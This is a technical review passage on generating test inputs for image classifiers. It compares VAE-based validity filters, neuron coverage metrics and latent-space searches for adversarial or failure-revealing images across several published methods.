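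DeepConcolic adapts concolic testing, a software technique that alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving for new inputs symbolically. The version in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) runs the network on the existing tests and finds an inactive neuron that one of them nearly activates. It then solves for a new image, close to that test, that activates the neuron. DeepConcolic has its own validity check, which passes an image if it lies within a fixed distance of some image with a known label. To collect adversarial examples, Sun and colleagues set this distance to 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, or to 100 altered pixels.

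### What the VAE rejected

Dola and colleagues tested eight networks. Four classify MNIST digits. Three of these belong to the LeNet family and have 52 to 268 neurons, and the fourth is a custom network with 1,300. The other four classify SVHN and are much larger, with up to 28,884 neurons. DeepXplore and DLFuzz each started from 500 random test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and ran for up to 12 hours.

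The VAE rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied widely by tool, network and kind of change. It rejected every DeepConcolic test on both datasets. It rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz tests for the three LeNets, under 1% for the custom MNIST network, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN networks. For DeepXplore on MNIST, the rate depended on how the images were changed. The VAE rejected more than 90% of the occlusion tests on all four networks and less than 1% of the blackout tests. It rejected 94% of the lighting tests on LeNet-1, 63% on LeNet-5, and less than 1% on the other two.

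The black background of MNIST probably explains much of this. Blackout can only darken pixels, so it leaves the background alone and removes bits of the pen stroke. An occlusion rectangle can brighten background pixels, which the VAE penalises heavily. Lighting changes brighten or darken the image depending on the network's average gradient, so some networks' tests get grey backgrounds while for others the background can stay black. On SVHN, which has no standard background, the ranking was different, with occlusion and blackout both leading to more rejections than lighting.

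The rejected tests may still have been useful. DLFuzz's changes are nearly invisible, and Guo and colleagues could recognise every image they checked, though their images came from a different run. The DeepConcolic result is the most extreme but has the narrowest basis, since all the tests for a network were generated from one seed image.

### Neuron coverage

In ordinary software testing, coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run, for example the share of its statements. This is useless for a neural network, because nearly any input runs all the code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images reached 100% code coverage on every network they tried. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold $t$:

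$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

$T$ is the set of tests and $N$ the set of neurons. (The published formula has "for all" in place of "there exists", which would count only the neurons that every test activates. Their wording makes the intended meaning clear.)

A conventional program handles malformed inputs in separate code, so those inputs add coverage only there. In a classifier, a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as a real one. Dola and colleagues illustrate this with LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The first 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of them (a coverage of 0.692), and the first 100 rejected tests activated 35. Together the two sets activated 42 (0.808). Another 100 accepted tests might also have activated more neurons, so the increase may not be due to the rejected images being strange.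 With DLFuzz, the rejected tests activated no neurons beyond the 24 that the accepted tests had activated.

They also compared accepted and rejected tests on all eight networks, using neuron coverage and three finer criteria. The first of the three divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into 100 sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The other two count outputs outside that range, so tests score higher when they produce activations that no training image did. In 72% of the comparisons, the rejected tests matched or beat the accepted ones.

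This figure is less striking than it looks. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests could not have lower coverage. For the other two tools, the published tables give 38 out of 64 (59%), with 27 of 32 for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. The accepted and rejected sets also differ in size, and a larger set tends to cover more. The data do support the weaker conclusion that high coverage is not evidence of good tests, because a tool can reach it with images unlike anything in the training data.

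DeepXplore's own experiments are consistent with this. On MNIST, Pei and colleagues ran the search three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found, from 871 to 776 in the first run. They defend the term by arguing that it made the tests more diverse. But they measure diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, so the same numbers could mean that the images had moved further from real data.

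Others have since criticised coverage-driven testing tools. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that these tools find errors because they search for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributes little. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the images less natural. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, report that retraining a network on gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven tools uncover, so the tools seem to find different defects than the attacks do.

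### Putting the VAE into the objective

Dola and colleagues' own generator takes the objective of an existing gradient-based tool, which they call $obj_1$, and adds the VAE's density for the current image. For each seed image $x$ it repeats these steps:

1. The program encodes $x$, draws a single latent code, and computes $obj_2$, the density that the decoder gives $x$ for that code.
2. It adds the two objectives, $obj = obj_1 + \lambda \cdot obj_2$, and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels of $x$.
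3. It applies the tool's constraints to the gradient, for example the rule that all pixels must change by the same amount.
4. It moves the image one step: $x \leftarrow x + s \cdot \text{gradient}$.
5. It computes the reconstruction probability of the new image. If this is at least the threshold $\alpha$ and the image also makes the network fail, the image joins the test suite and the program goes on to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 1, until the budget of iterations runs out.

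The VAE is therefore used twice. In step 2 it steers the search towards images that it reconstructs well, but a large enough gain in $obj_1$ can outweigh a worse reconstruction. Step 5 removes every image that fails the threshold, and only this step guarantees that all tests in the final suite meet it.

The VAE affects the gradient in step 2, before step 3 applies the constraints, so it can only influence which of the allowed changes the tool makes. Under the lighting constraint, it affects only whether each iteration makes the image brighter or darker.

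Step 1 has another weakness if a programmer follows it literally, because it uses the density instead of its logarithm. The gradient of a density is the density times the gradient of its logarithm. In the earlier example, where a grey background lowers the density by a factor of $10^{130}$, this gradient would shrink by a similar factor. The VAE would then have almost no effect on the images that need it. Using the logarithm avoids this.

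### More accepted tests per seed

To evaluate the method, Dola and colleagues added it to DeepXplore and compared it with plain DeepXplore followed by the same filter. Each version got the same 200 seeds per dataset, with at most 30 iterations and one test per seed.

| Network | Accepted tests, DeepXplore | Accepted tests, with VAE | Minutes, DeepXplore | Minutes, with VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
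| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 1 | 29 | 104 | 97 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 3 | 54 | 103 | 74 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 3 | 56 | 97 | 60 |
| Custom (MNIST) | 29 | 52 | 47 | 55 |
| ALL-CNN-A (SVHN) | 12 | 17 | 65 | 97 |
| ALL-CNN-B (SVHN) | 9 | 20 | 67 | 98 |
| ALL-CNN-C (SVHN) | 11 | 21 | 70 | 90 |
| VGG19 (SVHN) | 53 | 83 | 131 | 144 |

Dola and colleagues report 5.6 times as many accepted tests overall on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, though the counts in the table give 5.3 and 1.7. The MNIST figure is so high mainly because almost none of plain DeepXplore's images passed the filter on the three LeNets. On LeNet-1, it produced 1,832 images that made the networks disagree, and only one passed. With the VAE in the objective, 29 of 882 such images passed. On the custom network, all 52 passed.

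The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Most of the reduction came from MNIST, where the time per test (the minutes in the table divided by the number of tests) fell from 9.7 minutes to 1.5. On SVHN it fell only from 3.9 to 3.0, and all four runs took longer in total because differentiating through the VAE added more time than the search saved.

Even the improved version found an accepted failure for only about 24% of seeds on MNIST and 18% on SVHN. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since Dola and colleagues tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and kept the best configuration.

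### A second generative model disagrees

Dola and colleagues repeated the audit with PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, in place of the VAE. They set its threshold the same way, and its F-measure was about as good as the VAE's, at 0.99 on MNIST and 0.92 on SVHN.

Like the VAE, PixelCNN++ rejected all DeepConcolic tests, and on MNIST it rejected most occlusion tests and accepted the blackout tests. Overall, it rejected fewer DeepXplore tests than the VAE did. It rejected far more DLFuzz tests, with all of them rejected on MNIST and more than 60% on SVHN. For the custom MNIST network, the VAE rejected under 1% of DLFuzz tests, while PixelCNN++ rejected 100%.

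Dola and colleagues say the two sets of results follow the same trend, though the numbers depend on the model. That seems to understate the difference for DLFuzz, because the second model completely reverses the result for one network. A likely reason is that DLFuzz spreads a faint pattern over the image. A model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours can penalise that pattern at hundreds of pixels, while a VAE decoder with larger variances hardly penalises it. The DLFuzz result also supports the doubt about thresholds set with pictures of clothes. The 42% figure is therefore specific to the VAE they used.

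### Searching against the score

In the main experiment, the same VAE is used to guide the search and to determine which results count. Every test in the suite therefore passes by definition, and the gain of 5.6 times shows that the optimiser is good at raising this particular score. An independent check would be to run the VAE-guided tests through PixelCNN++ or show them to people. Dola and colleagues did neither, and used PixelCNN++ only on the original tools' output.

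There is a general reason to worry about this. An optimiser that climbs a learned score will also climb its errors. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, showed that small pixel changes can mislead a VAE just as they mislead a classifier. They tried three attacks, mostly on VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an additional GAN discriminator:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the latent codes and then applies an ordinary adversarial attack to the encoder and classifier together.
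- The reconstruction attack changes an image until its reconstruction matches that of a chosen target image.
- The latent attack changes an image until its code matches the target's code. This was the most effective overall.

On MNIST, the latent attack altered 100 digits other than zero by about 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), and the decoder reconstructed almost all of them as zeros. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on the reconstructions. On SVHN, the latent attack made about 85 of 100 house numbers come out as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for the reconstruction attack.

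However, these attacks don't produce a high reconstruction score. If a 7 goes in and a 0 comes out, the two images differ at many pixels, so the reconstruction probability drops and a validator would tend to reject the 7. An image that no longer shows a readable digit but still reconstructs well would defeat Dola and colleagues' filter. Kos and colleagues did not look for such images. Their experiments show that an encoder can behave very differently a short distance from real data. Errors in the score are therefore more likely there, but the experiments don't establish how large they are.

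Such scores are known to favour plain and blurred images, so a search that rewards a higher score might fade or simplify the seed until the classifier fails. The resulting test would score well above the filter's threshold, though a person might be unsure of its label.

The search also stays near its seeds. Thirty gradient steps from a handwritten 4 can change the shading or part of a stroke, but they are unlikely to produce a 4 in another handwriting. The VAE has learned how handwriting varies, but the algorithm uses it only to score images. The algorithm also needs the classifier's gradients, so, as *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) notes, testers must generate new tests for each version of the network. With a generator that doesn't need access to the network's internals, they need new tests only when the dataset changes.

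### Later distribution-aware testing

Some later methods keep the VAE but use it at a different stage. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) uses it to choose which regions of the input space to test, based on an estimate of how densely the encoded dataset fills each part of latent space. It then searches for a failure within a small ball of pixel changes around an image from a chosen region. The VAE does not score each changed image, so the optimiser has no score to exploit, and the small radius is again the only reason to believe that the changed image keeps its label.

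In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced a coverage measure called input distribution coverage. *TEASMA* (2023) explains that the measure divides the latent space of a VAE into partitions and counts how many combinations of features a test set contains. There are far too many possible combinations to consider them all, since ten latent dimensions with ten intervals each would give ten billion. The measure therefore considers only small groups of dimensions at a time. For pairs, the same example gives 45 pairs with 100 cells each, or 4,500 cells. The measure also excludes out-of-distribution inputs, so a tool cannot raise its coverage with images that the VAE rejects, but it still depends on the VAE to identify them.

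Neuron coverage remains in use despite the criticism. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, offer it alongside input distribution coverage in a single tool, partly because practitioners find the separate research prototypes hard to run. Researchers have also tried to fix it, and one well-known attempt is NLC, a "distribution-aware" criterion based on the distribution of neuron outputs, not of images. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure, since its value can fall when a tester adds a test and depends on the order of the tests.

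Several search criteria in *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) reward distance from the training data, the opposite of Dola and colleagues' approach. The method mutates images with fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness, and drops the usual limits on pixel distance because they would exclude such changes. One criterion estimates the density $\hat f$ of the training images' activations in a late layer and scores a new image by $-\log \hat f(x)$. The search keeps a mutated image if it scores higher than its parent, which means that its activations lie where the estimated density is lower.

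Both directions can make sense, because the aims differ. Vekariya and colleagues look for rare conditions and rely on the choice of transformations to keep the images meaningful. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on held-out mutated images by 77.5 percentage points on average and lowered it by only 0.4 points on the original test set. But the held-out images also inherit their labels from the seeds, so even if fog has hidden a digit completely, the seed's label still counts as the correct answer.

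## Searching for failures in a generator's latent space

Dola and colleagues' method searches over pixels and uses a VAE to score the resulting images. A latent search instead changes a code $z$, which a generator $g$ (the decoder of a VAE or the generator of a GAN) turns into an image $g(z)$ for the classifier $f$ to label. This image may not be close to a labelled one, so each method needs its own source for the expected label.

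### Random sampling around a code

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that pixel attacks produce noise a classifier is unlikely to meet in use. They start from a real input $x$ and look for the nearest code whose output gets a different prediction:

$$x^* = g(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

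A GAN has no encoder, so a second network, the inverter $I$, is trained to estimate the latent code of an input $x$. Its loss penalises the difference between $x$ and $g(I(x))$, and the difference between a random code $z$ and $I(g(z))$. The condition on the right compares two predictions of the same classifier, so the seed needs no label.

The search needs only the classifier's predictions, which means that it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests:

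1. Record the prediction $f(x)$ and the code $z' = I(x)$, and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw $N$ random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, and add each to $z'$.
3. Decode the $N$ new codes and classify the results.
4. If every prediction equals $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the misclassified candidate whose code is nearest to $z'$.

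For images, Zhao and colleagues used $N = 5000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$. On MNIST, with codes of 64 numbers, the nearest candidates that changed the prediction of LeNet (a small convolutional network) were on average 1.61 from the seed's code. Reaching that distance in steps of 0.01 takes about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries for one image. Another version of the search samples a wide range first, then repeatedly narrows it around the nearest success. It gave similar results about four times faster.

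The loop stops only when the prediction changes, so it returns a "failure" for every seed it finishes. Even with a perfect classifier, the radius would grow until the image really showed another digit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the code preserve the class, and that large changes sometimes broke this assumption. In an experiment on photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the prediction from "church" to "tower" by sharpening a roof, narrowing a building or changing a tree into a tower. The new prediction may be correct if the picture now shows a tower.

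The distances are more informative than the individual failures. A random forest with 90.5% test accuracy had an average distance of 1.24, compared with 1.61 for LeNet at 98.7%. Across 80 classifiers of different sizes and training regimes, average distance closely followed test accuracy, so a tester could rank models without labelled data. But the search must go further to find failures in a better model, which makes the label more doubtful. In a pilot study with 20 seeds and 13 responses per question, people judged that 88% of the images found for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. Participants were asked whether the images looked natural and were close to the original, but not which digit they showed.

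Zhao and colleagues applied the same search to sentences, which have no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. An autoencoder for text turned each sentence into a code of 100 numbers. The classifiers being tested had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence said that a man in shorts is grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicted it. The search changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", and one classifier then decided that it followed from the first. This failure is convincing because the new sentence is still a contradiction. Other changes to the codes altered the meaning completely. For example, variations on a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar included "A man is playing with an elephant."

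For machine translation, the search used a rule instead of a label. It looked for English sentences that contained two particular verbs but whose German translations contained only one of them. In October 2017, it found that Google Translate dropped "eating" from a sentence about people sitting in a living room eating.

### Starting from noise and a chosen class

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song et al. (2018) search without a seed image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently, even if the dataset contains nothing similar. To find such images, they train an auxiliary-classifier GAN, a conditional GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes noise $z$ and a class $y$. A second classifier $c$, trained together with the GAN, encourages the generator to produce images of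 the class it was given.

To make an image of class $y_s$ that the target classifier $f$ assigns to class $y_t$, they minimise

$$\log\frac{1}{f(y_t \mid x)} + \lambda_1 D(z) + \lambda_2 \log\frac{1}{c(y_s \mid x)}, \qquad x = g(z, y_s)$$

The first term rewards the wrong answer from the target classifier $f$. The second, $D(z)$, keeps the search near its random starting code by penalizing how far each number in the code moves beyond a small allowance $\epsilon$, averaged over the code. The third rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still places in the intended class. The program runs gradient descent on $z$ for 100 to 500 steps. If $f$ still does not give the wrong answer, the program draws new noise and starts again. The search requires the gradients of $f$.

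Song and colleagues limit $z$ because otherwise the search might end at the same image every time. A limit on pixel changes serves to preserve the seed image's label, but here there is no seed label to preserve. The expected label comes from the class given to the generator, with the auxiliary classifier as a further check. On MNIST, however, they set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in every attack, which removes this check, so the label depends on the generator alone. *AT-GAN* (2019) concludes that the method needs human evaluation even with the check, because an image that the auxiliary classifier labels correctly may not look realistic to people.

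Song and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each image or mark it as showing no class, and took the majority vote as its true label. This procedure gave the right label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits, but all five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images.

The target classifiers had two kinds of protection against pixel attacks. Certified classifiers come with a proof, for many images, that no pixel change below a given size can alter the prediction. Adversarially trained classifiers were trained on PGD-style attacks on their own training images. The faces in CelebA were labelled female or male.

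| Target classifier | Pixel attacks that succeed | Latent-search images with the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by Raghunathan and colleagues' method (MNIST) | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified by Kolter and Wong's method (MNIST) | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained, Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

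The percentages in the two columns have different denominators. For pixel attacks, the percentage is the share of attacked images whose prediction changes. The latent search restarts until the classifier gives a wrong answer, so all its images count as misclassified by design, and the percentage is the share that people assigned to the intended class. A classifier that makes such errors very rarely could get the same figure after a longer search. The results also don't contradict the certificates, which cover only images within a pixel distance of 0.1 from a real one. Song and colleagues showed that classifiers with these protections still make many other errors. They generated 10,000 digits for each certified classifier, and people read nearly 9,000 of them as the intended digit. The share was much lower for 1s, at 48% and 57%.

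Most of these errors were specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues took the verified images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and tested them on other networks. The same architecture without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, and the most affected of the other networks, one of the certified ones, classified 77.1% correctly. People shown a real digit and a generated one picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD images 88% to 93% of the time when the attacks were strong enough to fool the certified classifiers about as often as the generated images did.

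A variant adds a small trainable pixel change to the generator's output, so that the attack searches codes and pixels together. This raised the share from 84.2% to 91.6% on SVHN, lowered it from 91.1% to 86.7% on CelebA, and made no difference on MNIST. Song and colleagues also point out that a pixel attack is a special case of this variant, in which the "generator" looks up the $z$-th test image and $z$ stays fixed, so that only the pixel change is optimised.

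Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a generated image to keep its intended label. A generator turns a latent code of a few numbers into many pixels, whereas a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For a linear function with random, independent and bounded weights, a small change to the input moves each output less when there are fewer inputs. So if a small change in the latent code causes a disagreement, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They call their assumptions relatively strong, and trained networks do not have random, independent weights. The bound also concerns the average change per pixel, which barely moves when a handful of pixels close a gap in a digit and change its identity.

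A later paper, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), criticised the method for leaving the GAN unchanged. It reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly defends a classifier against the method, because the classifier can learn to be correct everywhere the search can reach. The paper's own method trains the generator against the target classifier and then needs only one pass through the generator per image. A fixed generator is a weakness for an attacker but may be an advantage for a tester who wants to repair the classifier.

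### A bounded change to the code

Stutz and colleagues use the same optimisation problem as PGD but place a decoder between the change and the classifier. They encode a labelled image $x$ as $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ and look for the change $\zeta$ (zeta) to the code that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

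The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the decoder to the code. After each step, the program clips every number in the code to within $\eta$ of its original value. Stutz and colleagues used codes of 10 numbers with $\eta = 0.3$ and, for learned decoders, also kept each number between $-2$ and $2$. Each attack had up to 40 steps and five random starts, as in their pixel attack.

Each class had its own VAE-GAN encoder and decoder. If the seed is a 5, the search can only produce images from the decoder trained on 5s, so the images are expected to keep that label. The bound $\eta$ gives some further support for this. Neither the class-specific decoder nor the bound guarantees the label, because the attack cannot compute whether it is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain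 than ordinary pixel-space ones.

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues ran a gradient-based search over the latent codes of a conditional VAE, which takes the class as an extra input. On MNIST and a dataset of German traffic signs, their method found up to 75 times as many failing tests as random sampling of the latent space.

### Hill climbing and a genetic algorithm

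Kang and colleagues use gradient-free search methods from software engineering. Their tool, SINVAD, encodes an MNIST digit as 400 numbers, about half the number of pixels in the image.

The search for an unfamiliar image uses a form of hill climbing to minimise $|\mathrm{LSA}(i) - t|$, where $i$ is the image and $t$ the chosen degree of unfamiliarity. LSA, or likelihood-based surprise adequacy, measures how unlikely the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are, given the activations on training data. The program starts from a random latent code, adds Gaussian noise to one of its numbers, keeps the change if the objective falls, and moves on to the next number.

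Kang and colleagues' latent-space search produced a digit and its pixel version produced static, but this contrast is less informative than it appears. They show one pair of images, and the pixel search did not start from a real digit, whereas a random code usually decodes to something digit-like before the search begins. The experiment shows that the decoder helps compared with an unguided search through pixel space, but PGD attacks do not search that way.

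For changing the prediction on a particular image $i_0$, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and alters the best candidates. It adds random noise to the code of $i_0$ to create a population of codes. In each generation it splices pairs of codes at a random point, adds a little noise and keeps the candidates with the lowest value of

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = N(i_0) \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

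where $N$ returns the predicted class and $E$ is the encoder. The infinite value rules out images with an unchanged prediction. Among the rest, the algorithm prefers those closest to the seed in latent space.

Kang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tackle almost the same problem, finding the nearest code that changes the prediction, but they interpret the result in opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues call it a natural adversarial example and assume that it keeps its class. Kang and colleagues expect an ambiguous image on the border between two classes, and their example could be a 4 or a 9. Both may be right, depending on the classifier. The result is a true failure if the classifier's boundary lies well inside the region of clear 4s. If the boundary is where people would put it, the result is a borderline digit with no single correct label.

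To check that the images were near the classifier's decision boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. The summed standard deviation was 0.75 for 10,000 images from the genetic algorithm and 0.14 for ordinary MNIST test images.

Other objectives need only small changes to the formula. To compare two networks $N$ and $N'$, SINVAD multiplies the distance by

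$$m = 2 + N_p(i)[c] - N'_p(i)[c]$$

where $c$ is the class that $N'$ gives the seed, and $N_p(i)[c]$ is the probability that $N$ gives that class for the new image. The factor falls towards 1 as $N$ abandons $c$ while $N'$ stays with it. As with DeepXplore, a disagreement on a clear image reveals an error without a true label. (In the published formula, the acceptance condition compares $N$ on the new image with $N'$ on the seed. Two networks that had both switched to the same new class would therefore pass.)

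A third objective requires a particular target class. Kang and colleagues counted how often the algorithm could turn one digit into another in 1,000 attempts. They then trained networks on data in which a growing share of 0s and 1s had swapped labels. The success rate between these two classes rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, but the error on the standard test set rose only once many labels were wrong. The search's success rate can therefore reveal a weak boundary between two classes even if the individual images have no reliable label.

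In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) extended SINVAD to small versions of ImageNet photographs and had people confirm that its images were confusing. They prefer a model without class labels because a class-conditional generator, like Song and colleagues', is built to produce one class at a time, which makes images between classes harder to reach.

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a tool that generates tests without iterative search. LATTE encodes a seed and several "anchors", which are real images from other classes. For each anchor, it moves the seed's code one step of a chosen length towards the anchor's code and decodes the result. The generative model is a VQ-VAE, a VAE with a fixed list of permitted code vectors, so LATTE replaces each vector in the changed code with the nearest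 one on the list before decoding. The tester then checks whether the prediction differs from the one for the seed, or whether two networks disagree. Duan and colleagues call a changed prediction an instability rather than a definite error, which is appropriate because every step moves the seed's code towards a different class.

### Putting the decoder in front of the network

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, leave the search to existing tools. They join the decoder $M$ to the front of the network $N$ and give the combined network $N \circ M$ to any tool that accepts neural networks. Its input is now a code. A falsifier looks for a code that violates a required property, and a verifier tries to prove that there is none:

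$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d: \; \phi\big(N(M(z))\big)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the code and $\phi$ is a property, a condition on the network's outputs that can be used in place of a label. One of their properties for Fashion-MNIST requires that whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". If the search covers all possible pixel values, the network will almost certainly violate this property somewhere, probably on static. Placing the decoder before the network limits the search to images that the decoder can generate.

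Toledo and colleagues tested 20 properties of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, five times each, with three verifiers and four falsifiers based on adversarial attacks. Using the decoder reduced the number of violations found from 85 to 71 for PGD and from 74 to 56 for DeepFool, another gradient attack. The falsifiers returned what looked like noise without the decoder, but most of the images they returned with it looked somewhat like clothes.

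To measure the improvement, they had a larger VAE reconstruct each image 100 times and averaged the structural similarity between the image and its reconstructions, a score that is 1 for identical images. The median rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. However, images from the decoder tended to score higher than the median for real test images. Evidently a VAE can easily reconstruct another VAE's output, so the score is biased toward images that come from a VAE.

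The decoder also made some proofs possible. The verifier nnenum proved 25 cases with the decoder in place, though this number must include repeated runs because there were only 20 properties. But to suit the verifiers, Toledo and colleagues had to use a tiny decoder with a two-number code and 24 hidden neurons. Its possible outputs form a two-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional space. Hardly any real photograph of clothing lies exactly on this sheet, and a proof about the sheet does not extend to the photographs near it.

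For a larger network that steers a drone from camera images, Toledo and colleagues used only PGD, because the verifiers did not scale to it. Without a generative model, PGD found violations of all ten properties in all five runs. With a VAE in front of the network, PGD found 28 violations of six properties, and with a GAN it found nine violations of two properties. Where PGD found no violation, the property may hold over the decoder's outputs, or PGD may have missed a violation.

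The choice of $c$ determines how much of the prior the search covers. Toledo and colleagues write that $c = 5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single Gaussian number. For the 512-number codes of the drone models, the box with $c = 5$ contains about 99.97% of the prior, and the box with $c = 3$ only about 25%. A ball of radius 5 would contain almost none of it, because a typical code of that length lies about 22.6 from the centre.

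### Access and cost

| Method | Access to the classifier | Work for one seed or attempt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | predictions | up to hundreds of thousands of queries | same as for the seed |
| Song and colleagues | gradients | 100 to 500 gradient steps, with restarts | class given to the GAN, then a human vote |
| Stutz and colleagues | gradients | at most 200 gradient steps | class of the decoder |
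| Kang and colleagues | predictions; probabilities or activations for some objectives | many generations of candidates | same as for the seed, or agreement between networks |
| Duan and colleagues | predictions | one query per anchor | same as for the seed, or agreement between networks |
| Toledo and colleagues | gradients or full weights, depending on the tool | mostly under 1.5 seconds for a successful attack; a one-hour limit for each verifier run | a rule about the outputs |

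The times in the last row are for the small Fashion-MNIST network. Every method also requires the tester to train a generative model, though one model can serve many classifiers of the same data. LATTE's images can be reused too, since they are made without the classifier. The other searches depend on a particular classifier and must be rerun when it changes.

Comparing running times leaves out the work of human labelling. Song and colleagues needed five human judgements per image, or 50,000 for the 10,000 images used against each certified classifier. Methods that expect the seed's prediction to hold skip this labelling because they assume what the label would be.

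### What a distance between codes means

A pixel limit has the same units for everyone. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, another tester can check this without knowing how the attack worked. A limit on codes depends on the generator, and the image change it permits can vary from one code to the next. For a small change $\zeta$,

$$\|g(z+\zeta) - g(z)\|_2^2 \approx \zeta^\top J^\top J\, \zeta$$

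where the matrix $J$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. Suppose that one number in the code controls the slant of a digit and another has almost no effect. A change of 0.3 in the first may be obvious, and the same change in the second invisible. The same holds for labels: 0.3 may be harmless in the middle of a class and decisive near its edge.

Distances in latent space also depend on the number of dimensions. Stutz and colleagues' limit of 0.3 on each of 10 numbers allows a total (L2) distance of at most 0.95, while the same limit on SINVAD's 400 numbers would allow 6. If the noise in SINVAD's initial population has a standard deviation of 1 in each number, the population starts about 20 from the seed, which is as far as a typical code is from the centre of the prior. Some of this distance may have no effect on the image, because VAEs with long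 codes often leave many of the numbers unused. Zhao and colleagues' distances of 1.61 on MNIST and 0.26 on sentences are likewise not comparable with each other, but their comparison of classifiers is sound because every classifier was tested with the same generator.

Even the axes of the latent space can be arbitrary. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so one could rotate all of a GAN's codes, adjust its first layer to compensate, and have a model that produces the same images with the same probabilities. A limit on each coordinate would then allow a different set of images, while an L2 limit would still allow the same set.

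Stutz and colleagues nevertheless argue that a norm on the manifold is much more meaningful than one on pixels. They are right about the kind of change it permits, since a small step in latent space might thicken a stroke or remove the tail of an 8, while a pixel attack adds a noise pattern. On their synthetic letters, whose codes are known transformation settings, the size of a step also has a clear meaning, such as a rotation by a certain angle. Step size has no such clear meaning with a learned decoder, so a tester has to look at the images to find out how far a class extends.

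At zero change, a pixel-space attack has the exact original image, while a latent search has only a reconstruction of it, which may already have lost a faint stroke. Zhao and colleagues, SINVAD and LATTE all compare the new prediction with the one for the original image. If the classifier gets the unchanged reconstruction wrong, the search can report a failure at a distance close to zero, even though the imperfect reconstruction caused it. A tester can detect this by classifying the reconstruction before the search starts.

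## How the generator, step size and truncation change the yield

Maryam and colleagues make this check before every search and drop any starting image that the classifier already gets wrong. The latent searches described so far are hard to compare because they differ in algorithm, classifier and generator all at once. To address this, Maryam and colleagues keep the algorithm and classifier the same for each dataset and vary only the generator and step size.

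### One search, three kinds of generator

The study compared VAEs, conditional GANs and Stable Diffusion on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bear and pizza). It used a pretrained version of Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned for five epochs, because training the model from scratch would have taken too much compute.

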